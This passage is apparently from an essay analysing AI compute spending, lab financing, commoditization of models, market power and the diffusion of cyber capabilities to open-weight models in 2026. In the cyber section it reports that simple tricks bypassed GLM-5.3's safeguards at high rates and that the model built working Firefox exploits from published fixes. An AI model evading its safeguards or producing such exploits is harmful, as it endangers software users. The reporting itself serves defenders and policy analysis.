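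Two explanations for the difference are plausible. Anthropic may get more from experiments, reinforcement learning and running its own models as researchers than it would from a larger final run. Or it may be preparing for larger runs, since the biggest sites reached their present size only this year and models trained there would appear later. The figures can't rule out the second explanation, but these data centers don't prove that larger final training runs are still worthwhile.

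Research spending is also harder to separate from spending on customer service than it appears in the accounts. When customers use more AI, they take chips that researchers were using, and the lab has to rent more. Anthropic might record the new compute as research spending even though customer demand caused the purchase. This may have happened with some of the $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute, because an experiment can often wait a few months for cheaper chips and a customer usually can't.

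### Insurance and keeping chips from rivals

A lab may also buy more compute than it expects to need. Suppose it earns $2 from each dollar of compute it uses and can rent out the rest for 50 cents on the dollar. It then misses $1 of profit for each dollar of compute it is short, but loses only 50 cents for each dollar of compute it doesn't need. The lab should buy another dollar of compute whenever the chance of needing it is above one in three, so it will buy some that it thinks it probably won't use. Its spending can therefore reflect the greater loss from buying too little more than its forecast of how much it will need.

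Running short of compute was expensive for Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in December 2025 that some companies were taking too much risk, and said in February that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of the others, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In April OpenAI told investors that its compute gave it an advantage over Anthropic. Within days Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years for up to five gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Kim argues that Anthropic had underestimated demand and OpenAI had been right, and the premium Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the third quarter supports that argument.

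Insurance can't be the whole explanation, because a company that mainly wanted insurance would have spare chips, and Anthropic didn't have enough. It explains the long-term commitments better than it explains current spending.

The largest owners of chips rent them to rivals. If they were buying chips to keep them from competitors, we would expect them to leave some idle or at least refuse to rent them to rivals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that SpaceX has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic while selling competing AI. Anthropic warns its investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first in a shortage, but so far they have continued to rent to it.

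Competition could still push up spending in a less deliberate way. If OpenAI expects Anthropic to buy more chips, it may buy more to avoid falling behind, and Anthropic may reason the same way, even though both might prefer that neither bought so much. OpenAI's pitch to its investors suggests that this matters, but spending figures alone can't show how much.

### Whose money is at stake

A builder needs much less confidence in demand when lenders bear much of the loss. Suppose a $38 billion site will return $60 billion if demand stays strong and $10 billion if it doesn't. A company that pays for the site itself should build only if it thinks the chance of strong demand is at least 56%. If it puts in $8 billion and borrows the other $30 billion against the site alone, it can lose only the $8 billion. Ignoring interest, it should then build if the chance is at least 27%.

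Lenders who understand this will charge more interest to cover the risk. If they know as much as the builder and charge enough to break even, the required chance goes back up to 56%. Borrowing therefore weakens the argument from spending mainly when lenders are badly informed or a third party protects them from losses.

Both may apply to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the company's plans. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy over a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has agreed to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of this, up to a reported $29 billion. Another $15.2 billion is paying for five data centers that Anthropic will rent through a company called Fluidstack. If Fluidstack can't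 pay, Google will cover part of the lenders' loss.

Broadcom and Google profit when they sell more chips, so they have a reason to support these loans even if they have doubts about scaling. The remaining $4.5 billion of the chip debt is better evidence, because those lenders are unprotected and get paid last. They receive 8.5% interest, against 5.75% on most of the protected debt. If they would lose everything in a default, the extra 2.75 points compensate them for roughly a 2.5% chance of default each year. If they would get half their money back, the extra interest covers about a 5% chance. These lenders apparently think Anthropic will probably pay its rent for five years. It could do that by selling models no better than today's, so their confidence is weak evidence that models will keep improving.

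Anthropic itself has more at stake than these arrangements suggest. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it has paid for most of its compute with revenue from customers. But its future commitments are about six times the $146.6 billion that Nolan reports it has in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it owes much of that money even if it uses little of the compute. Kahn notes that most of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave at short notice, and that customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases by June.

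Anthropic's leaders are therefore risking the company, which is strong evidence that they expect demand to grow. But a bankrupt company can't pay what it owes, so its landlords, lenders and suppliers would bear most of a large loss.

OpenAI depends more on investors. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts its 2025 costs at $34 billion on revenue of $13 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which also owns a large stake in OpenAI. Because of these losses, OpenAI's budget reflects its investors' beliefs as well as its researchers' knowledge. The spending may still be sensible, since a growing company can pay now for models it will sell later.

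### The doubts of late 2026

Shareholders also stake their own money, and many became more pessimistic in the fall. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that fears about AI spending helped wipe $1 trillion off the value of companies in the Nasdaq 100 index in October. The broader Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5 alone, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Technology shares fell again on December 4.

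Shareholders know less about unreleased models than the labs do, though they also have less reason to talk up the technology. It is hard to tell which of their beliefs had changed. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and returns, but also feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Someone who sells shares because they expect slower construction may still think compute is extremely valuable. If fewer sites get built, the chips already running could even earn more.

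The Bank of England was more worried about debt. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." Amazon's April deal with Anthropic is an example of circular financing. Amazon invested $5 billion, with an option for up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's compute. Adding Amazon's investment to Anthropic's spending would count some of the same money twice, and the two aren't independent signs of confidence.

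Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to limit the growth of compute in the near term, because lenders had supported Anthropic's plans when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. This is good evidence of what lenders were willing to do in early 2026, but it is less reassuring now that share prices have fallen. Epoch AI had also found in June that capital spending by the four big companies and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once it does, they need to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at the same pace.

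If lenders do pull back, spending could fall even if the labs don't change their minds about compute. Like the boom, a slowdown in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence of whether bigger training runs still work.

### Which belief the spending supports

The evidence best supports the view that companies that know a lot about AI expect compute of all kinds to earn more than it costs for at least the next few years, through some mixture of research and sales. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it uses most of its compute for research and gets most of the money from customers. Hoarding explains little of the companies' commitments, though insurance and borrowed money probably make them larger.

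The belief also covers a limited range. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that uncertain returns lead investors to build a little more and see what it earns before deciding again. A company that moves from one gigawatt to two has shown confidence in that doubling, but may have no opinion about a hundredfold increase.

The bet could also be wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both had excellent information in 2025 and disagreed about how much compute to buy, so at least one of them misjudged the market. Many companies are now making the same bet, but that is less reassuring than it seems because they watch each other, share suppliers and often invest in one another. Anthropic's mistake was buying too little, which it could fix within months by paying more for short-term compute. A company that buys too much would still owe its share of about $8.5 billion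 a year for every gigawatt, and would be trying to rent out its chips while everyone else was too.

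## If good models are cheap, who holds power in the AI market?

A company that owes billions for data centers has to sell its models for much more than they cost to run. It can do that only if customers can't easily get something as good elsewhere. Because rival models now arrive within months, many people expect AI models to become commodities, like wheat or electricity, which buyers choose almost entirely on price.

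### How commoditization works

Suppose three companies sell equally good models, each pays $1 to run its model on a customer's task, and customers can switch for free. If one company charges $3, another can take its customers by charging $2.90. The undercutting continues until the price is barely above $1, which is too low for any of them to recover what they spent on research and training.

A seller escapes this if its model is better or if leaving is a nuisance. The most it can charge is roughly

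p = c + v + s

Here c is the price of the best alternative, v is how much more the better model is worth to the customer, and s is the customer's cost of switching. If the alternative costs $1 per task, the better model saves a programmer an extra $5 of time, and switching would cost $1 per task, the seller can charge up to about $7. The same model may translate a menu no better than its rivals, in which case v is zero for that job.

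If v and s both fall to zero, profit moves to whatever is still hard to replace. That might be a place on people's phones, a long relationship with customers, a cloud platform or the chips.

Selling access to open-weight models is already a commodity business, because anyone with enough chips can download a model and offer it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies selling access to models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 in about a year, mostly because newcomers offered open-weight models. Some of these models had more than 20 sellers. Weighted by use, open-weight models changed price in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models. A closed model usually stayed at its launch price until its owner replaced it.

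### What the newest models earn

The case that frontier models are becoming commodities too starts with price. In January 2026, according to Luong, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored the same on Artificial Analysis's main index. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* adds that most office work doesn't need the smartest model. Mozilla's technology chief said an alternative can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks, and an investor predicted that open-weight models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

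Even if that prediction comes true, most of the money could still go to the frontier labs. If the other 5% of queries cost 50 times as much each, they would account for 72% of spending.

Anthropic's accounts allow a more direct test, because the price of a commodity stays close to the cost of producing it. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers, so it sold its answers for almost seven times what they cost to produce. The true ratio is somewhat lower. *Anthropic, First Read* (Collins, 2026) points out that Anthropic counts sales through cloud marketplaces gross, so its revenue includes the cut the cloud company keeps. Even if that cut were a fifth of all revenue, the ratio would still be above five.

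Companies behind the frontier earn far less than the leaders. NDTV cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot's revenue reached an annual rate of about $300 million in June. Anthropic's was over 150 times as high that quarter, although Moonshot's next model was only about five months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. The short lag can't explain all of that difference. Moonshot also gives its weights away, so other companies can sell its models, and Luong notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software.

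Customers evidently care about things that test scores don't measure. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same score in 2025, yet never reached 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. The size of v also varies by job. Programmers on OpenRouter mostly used models near the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much weaker ones.

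The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* predicts that users who gain little from quality will take the cheap open-weight model, while those who gain a lot will stay with the premium one. The premium seller's best response would be to lower its prices for the users in between. OpenAI's July 2026 price cuts, which left out its top model, fit this prediction.

So the newest models are not commodities, though last year's are close to it. The premium for the newest models may also be shrinking. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential." Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 147% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for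 its coding product is nearing saturation. A shortage of compute could also have slowed sales, so we can't infer from the slowdown alone that demand is weakening.

### Tokens and money on OpenRouter

People who think cheap models are winning often cite OpenRouter's weekly rankings. *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, held seven of the top ten places and 65.8% of all tokens in the last full week of November 2026. The three American models in the top ten had 7.3%. One DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion tokens, nearly 40% of the total. A year earlier, none of the top nine models were Chinese.

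The ranking by spending is very different. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (Liu, 2026) reports that in the previous week, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of customers' spending on coding, Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% and DeepSeek's leading model 5.2%. Customers therefore spent over four times as much on coding with Opus 5.5 as with the DeepSeek model, even though the DeepSeek model processed about nine times as many tokens across the whole site. If both models did the same mix of work, Opus would earn around 40 times as much per token. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) puts the usual gap between premium vendors and the rest at 10 to 30 times.

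OpenRouter is also an unusual sample. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's figures leave out developers' own services, cloud platforms, private machines and consumer apps. Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's users have signed up to a site that makes it easy to compare hundreds of models, so they are probably more likely than most to switch for a lower price.

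In February, TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at 1–2%. By late November, OpenRouter was handling about 1.1 quadrillion tokens a month, which might be 2–7% of the total if worldwide use has kept growing tenfold a year.

Surveys of businesses give almost the opposite picture. 42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)* cites an estimate from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Chinese open-weight models had 1% of companies' use. But OpenRouter doesn't count companies that download Chinese models and run them on their own machines either, so it may understate that use.

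### How easily customers leave

Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of companies use only one model in a given month. Most of the others do over 90% of their work with one model and seem to be trying out the rest. But the leading model on OpenRouter usually lost first place within a few months, which suggests that this concentration doesn't reflect loyalty.

Customers may stay loyal to a developer even as they keep changing models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly replaced older Sonnets and drew little use away from other companies' models. Tools built around a model may hold customers better than the model does. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a report for investors, argues that Claude Code is built so deeply into companies' software and compliance work that a better model from a rival wouldn't displace it.

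Surveys disagree about who leads among business customers.

| Survey | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Share of business use | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Expected share of spending in 2026 | 53% | 18% | 18% |
| ETR, March 2026 | Companies using it and planning to continue | 56% | 48% | 40% |

Each venture capital firm's survey ranks one of the firm's own investments first. Menlo has invested in Anthropic (TechBriefly, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market*, 2025), and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI (The Decoder, *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*). The firms also surveyed different people. Menlo's 150 respondents included start-ups that build AI products, while Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

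ETR, a research firm with no such reported stake, surveyed about 500 companies. SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now* reports that Claude's share in the survey rose from 21% to 48% in a year, while OpenAI's fell only from a peak of 62% to 56%. Many companies must have added Claude and kept OpenAI. Existing relationships evidently don't keep a strong rival out, but they help an older supplier keep some of the business.

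### Default placement

Most people don't compare AI models, so a company that controls what appears on their screens has an advantage. Google can put Gemini into Android phones, the Chrome browser and its search engine. According to PPC Land, Alphabet reported in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

OpenAI has no comparable phone or browser, yet its *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in total, and ChatGPT had a little over 800 million a year earlier. Both companies grew by about half. Gemini's figure is also easier to reach, because it counts anyone who opens the app once a month. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's market share at around 79% in March and Gemini's at 12%. Default placement probably helped Google catch up with rivals other than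 OpenAI, but after a year it had not displaced ChatGPT, which people already knew.

AI companies also earn very different amounts per user. Cohen and colleagues found that Gemini earned almost no direct revenue, so Google's other businesses were paying for it, and that Claude had under 1% of the market but charged a premium. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion. Different accounting explains part of that gap, and pricing helps explain the rest. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, and a company that runs agents all day uses a lot of tokens.

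Apple had the opposite problem from OpenAI, since it owned the phone but lacked a strong enough model. In June 2026 it turned to Google for the new version of Siri. The two companies developed the models together from Gemini's technology, and the models run on Apple's devices and in its private cloud (Charlton, *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*, 2026). Siri is still Apple's product and is separate from Google's app (Lovejoy, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, 2026). Users may also get to choose among other companies' models (iTech Post, *Apple Siri AI Model Choices Could Arrive With iOS 27 Release*, 2026).

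This arrangement gives Apple a lot of bargaining power. Apple keeps its customers and can look for another supplier later without asking anyone to buy a new phone. But it still needed a supplier, and very few companies could have offered a model that good. If Google had been the only one, it could have asked for much more.

Meta is the hardest case to explain if distribution matters more than anything else. It had billions of users and enormous data centers, and it gave its Llama models away, yet they had only 9% of business use in Menlo's 2025 survey. People use Instagram to see each other's pictures, so they may stay even if Meta's model is weak, but their presence doesn't give a bank a reason to build its software on Llama. Meta then spent heavily to catch up with the leading models, which would have made little sense if having so many users had been enough.

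### Serving a billion people

A company with a billion users also needs enough chips to answer them, and how many it needs depends heavily on the length of the prompts. Epoch AI's estimates from May imply that one of Nvidia's newest chips, running a model like Kimi K2.6, can generate about 5,900 tokens a second if prompts are 8,000 tokens long, but only about 150 if they are 128,000 tokens long. If a billion people each wanted 10,000 tokens a day, the company would have to generate an average of 116 million tokens a second. That would take about 20,000 chips with the shorter prompts, which are more typical of chat, and about 790,000 with the longer ones, which are common when an agent works through a big project.

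The first number is less than a twentieth of the capacity of Colossus 2, and the second is almost twice that capacity. A real service would need more, because people tend to use it at the same times of day. So any large technology company has enough compute to give a billion people a chatbot, but very few have enough to give them all a capable agent. As more work moves to agents, distribution without compute should become less valuable.

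Developers already lose sales this way. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers less than two days after launching Kimi K3 because it was running short of chips, NDTV reports. Anthropic's customers faced tighter usage limits and occasional outages in the spring, and Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) describes OpenAI courting those who were frustrated. *Demand for LLMs* suggests that capacity limits may keep any one company from taking the whole market. Open weights partly solve the problem because other companies can serve the customers Moonshot turns away, but those companies then collect most of the money.

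### Clouds and chips

Anthropic charges far more than its answers cost to produce, but it hasn't kept much of the difference. Rijo reports that the company had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, when it had to rent expensive short-term compute. Most of its compute goes to making new models.

Anthropic could stop that research and become very profitable for a while. But PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months. If the premium also halved every nine months, only a quarter of it would be left after a year and a half. A model company has to keep buying research compute to keep v above zero, so much of what its customers pay goes to the companies that supply its chips and data centers.

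The big cloud companies are in a good position because they get paid whichever lab wins. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their customers, take a cut, and rent out the machines that run it. Microsoft also sells office software, and The Decoder reports that it leads in AI applications for business, even though it depends heavily on other companies' models. A cloud company's power over a large lab is more limited. Anthropic rents from several of them, so when compute isn't scarce, it can bargain for better terms by threatening to move work to a competitor.

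Nvidia probably has the strongest position, with 80% to 95% of the market for AI chips. A customer can replace Claude with GPT in an afternoon, but a cloud company that wants to replace Nvidia has to design a chip, get TSMC to make it and rewrite a lot of software. Google and Amazon have done this, and Anthropic uses chips from both. As more of their chips reach the market, Nvidia will find it harder to keep its prices so high. Its profits also depend on the chip shortage, and would fall quickly if the labs decided they had bought too many chips.

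### Selling AI and being able to use it

Commercial power and the power that comes from a model's abilities can go to different people. If ten companies sell models that can find serious flaws in software, competition will push the price down and none of them will earn much from it. But the low price also makes the ability dangerous, because anyone who wants to break into a hospital's computers can afford it.

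Apple's deal is the reverse. Apple can choose which model hundreds of millions of people use when they talk to their phones. That choice is worth a great deal of money, but the deal doesn't let Apple do anything Google can't.

Anthropic can cut off a customer that misuses Claude, however much it pays, but Moonshot can't cut off someone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, and couldn't even if it dominated the market. A competition regulator should therefore look at default placement, cloud contracts and chip supply. An official worried about misuse has more reason to look at the cheapest model that can do the harm, even if its developer barely makes any money.

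## Does AI power come from reaching a capability or from staying ahead?

Some AI power comes from reaching a capability, and some comes from staying ahead. A model that can break into a hospital's computers stays dangerous after better models come out, but a company that earns its money by having the best model is at risk as soon as a competitor releases a better one. Efficiency gains let more people reach any fixed ability, but they don't by themselves take the lead from whoever has the most compute.

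### One improvement, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The variable i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts that money into operations at current hardware prices, and f_a converts the operations into performance, p, with current algorithms. As hardware and algorithms improve, reaching a given performance costs less, and a given amount of money buys better performance. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. For example, training a model to recognize pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then, almost anyone could afford to train that model, and a developer with $1,000 could train a better one.

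Suppose a large company can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a smaller company 10^25 and a university group 10^23, and these budgets never change. Ability X would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, so nobody has it yet. If methods improve tenfold a year, effective compute grows like this:

| Year | Large company | Smaller company | University group | Who can train a model with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
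| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^23 | nobody |
| 1 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^24 | the large company |
| 2 | 10^28 | 10^27 | 10^25 | both companies |
| 4 | 10^30 | 10^29 | 10^27 | all three |

If methods improved only threefold a year, the three would get X after 2.1, 4.2 and 8.4 years.

The large company stays ten times ahead of the smaller one. If a more dangerous ability, Y, takes 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, the large company reaches Y the same year the smaller company reaches X. So X spreads to everyone, but nobody overtakes the large company.

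The example assumes that budgets stay the same, everyone has the same methods, and developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that the biggest companies have raised their spending fastest and increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens their lead. But if the smaller company releases its model's weights in year 2, the university group gets X two years early and needs only enough chips to run the model.

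A constant lead in compute can also become less important over time. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement adds little value. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. Once the leader reaches it, followers can catch up because the leader has little room left to improve. Diminishing returns have a similar effect, since each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

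### Uses of AI and what they depend on

Whether a fixed ability is enough depends largely on whether someone on the other side is improving too.

| Use | What matters most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help in making a biological weapon | A fixed ability | Human bodies don't adapt when models improve |
| Summarizing patients' records | A fixed ability | An accurate summary is good enough |
| Breaking into software that nobody updates | A fixed ability | The flaws stay where they are |
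| Attacking a well-defended network | Being ahead | The defenders use AI too |
| Trading shares | Being ahead | The fastest trader takes the profit |
| Arguing a lawsuit | Being ahead | One side has to lose |
| Checking a billion lines of code | Quantity | More copies of a model read more code |

Pilz and colleagues note that in contests such as trading and lawsuits, the side with even a slightly better model can win most of the reward. Selling AI is similar to some extent, since customers pay a premium for the newest models.

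Weapons are the clearest case of a fixed ability. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. If so, a government with the best AI in the world would still be in danger from a group using a year-old model.

Success in a cyber attack can depend on reaching a capability or on staying ahead, depending on the target. If any hospital will do, an attacker can look for one with old software, so a fixed level of capability is enough. But breaking into a particular bank requires beating the defenses that bank is using at the time.

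### How far open-weight models trail in cyber capability

Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 Epoch AI put these models six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. That is about twice the general lag of 93 days that Raschka measured in December, although the two estimates use different tests.

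Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the estimate. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160 on a version of Epoch AI's capability index that covers only cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The estimate also measures the lag from October, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, when the model was only four or five months behind.

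Those shorter figures agree with AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares release dates. GLM-5.2, the previous version, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI also tested it in a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it seems to be shrinking.

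CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber attacks when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American models. So *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was a little early in June when it agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that powerful hacking tools could no longer be restricted to well-meaning users.

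By September he looked right. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 can build a complete, sophisticated attack by itself. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been the first model to do this, in April. They also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests on earlier open-weight models.

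Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index, five points above GLM-5.3, and the best models in October scored 171. GLM-5.3 is still well behind as a competitor, but it can already do what made people worry about Mythos Preview. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, so that test too shows more about attacks on passive targets than about an attack on a bank, which would respond.

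### What defenders can do with the delay

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz define the "critical period" as the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others. During this period, the leader can warn governments and build defenses. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview by giving only trusted defenders access at first. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

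The length of the delay matters a lot if defenders work steadily. If they fix a fifth of the remaining serious flaws each month, 11% are left after ten months, 21% after seven and 41% after four. Cutting the delay from ten months to four would therefore leave attackers almost four times as many flaws to exploit.

After a flaw is found, users still have to receive the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether AI could exploit flaws before that happens. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some fixes before it ships them to users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. An attacker could have read a victim's files and stolen their saved passwords just by getting them to load a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute.

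This is a serious problem for the argument that delay helps defenders, since attackers can learn where to look from every published repair. But if developers such as Mozilla shipped each fix on the day they published the code, attackers would have much less time to exploit the flaw, although people who put off updates would still be exposed.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a flood of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026, including some in PHP and GitLab, which many programmers use. The people who respond to such emergencies were overstretched. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, because more people were fixing things, but expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. It is too early to say whether the months gained with Mythos Preview were enough.

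A delay helps less when there is no good defense. For biological weapons, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling other things an attacker needs, for instance by screening synthetic DNA orders and restricting laboratory equipment. These measures still work after the model has spread.

### More copies of the same model

If two countries have equally good models but one can run nine times as many copies, that country is more powerful. Avi Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought in October 2026, argues that the ability to run more copies is America's real advantage over China. Parrack concludes that the United States can accept slower frontier research for the sake of safety while it goes on using AI, because its lead in research is only a few months but its lead in compute is several years.

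The "several years" estimate holds up fairly well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. If a country's total compute doubled that fast, it would grow ninefold in about 29 months. China's compute probably can't grow that fast under export controls, so catching up would take longer, even if the United States stopped buying chips.

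Parrack expects extra compute to help partly by speeding up research, though not in proportion. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The factor of 1.9 is roughly the square root of 3.5, so each doubling of compute would speed up research by about 40%.

Compute also provides labor. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Parrack thinks the ratio could be higher. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each country uses half a unit in total for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI workers and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes that the American labs don't duplicate each other's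 work. If five of them each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 6.5 units left, and the ratio would be 13 to 1.

The value of these copies depends on the job. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a certain flaw each time it searches a program. It has an 18% chance of finding the flaw in 20 searches and an 84% chance in 180. If the model can't recognize that kind of flaw, nine times as many searches still find nothing. If it finds the flaw half the time, 20 searches are already almost certain to find it. More copies help most with jobs that a model can do only some of the time, and with jobs that never run out, such as answering customers.

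Parrack also claims that nine times the compute would be enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. That seems too simple. If 900 defenders protect 100 power companies equally, each company has nine, but 100 attackers can all target the same company. Defenders have one big advantage in software, because a single repair can protect every company that uses the program. They have no similar advantage against a pathogen, which an attacker needs to design only once.

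Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. China's share is close to what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025, so pooling would remove most of a leading American lab's advantage in research speed, but it wouldn't change the total number of AI workers each country can run.

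Parrack also asks what happens if export controls fail while the United States is slowing down. Rhodium Group thinks the compute gap could shrink to three to one by 2030. If it did, and China used half its compute for research and the American labs together matched that amount, the United States would have five times as much compute left for other work as China, instead of 17 times as much. That is still a large lead, but it would make slowing down riskier.

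The remaining worry is that the United States might lose its lead in capability by accident, and more copies of a worse model are a poor substitute in a contest that depends on being ahead. But Parrack points out that the present lead isn't secure either, because China could take much of it overnight by stealing a model's weights, while nobody can steal a data center that way. An advantage in quantity is worth valuing because it is harder to lose suddenly, even if it can't do everything a better model can.

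### Compute thresholds in law

Laws on frontier AI often use training compute to decide which models to cover. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Training compute is convenient because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

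But a compute threshold has to fall about three- to tenfold a year to keep covering every model with a certain dangerous ability, and it has to rise as the largest training runs grow to keep covering only the frontier. The 10^26 FLOP threshold already doesn't cover most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Even the 10^25 threshold is only just above the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which matched a five-month-old frontier model on AISI's short cyber tasks.

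Anthropic (2026) has called since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. Its proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If efficiency improves three- to tenfold a year, the lower threshold should stay useful for one or two years longer than the higher one. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense.

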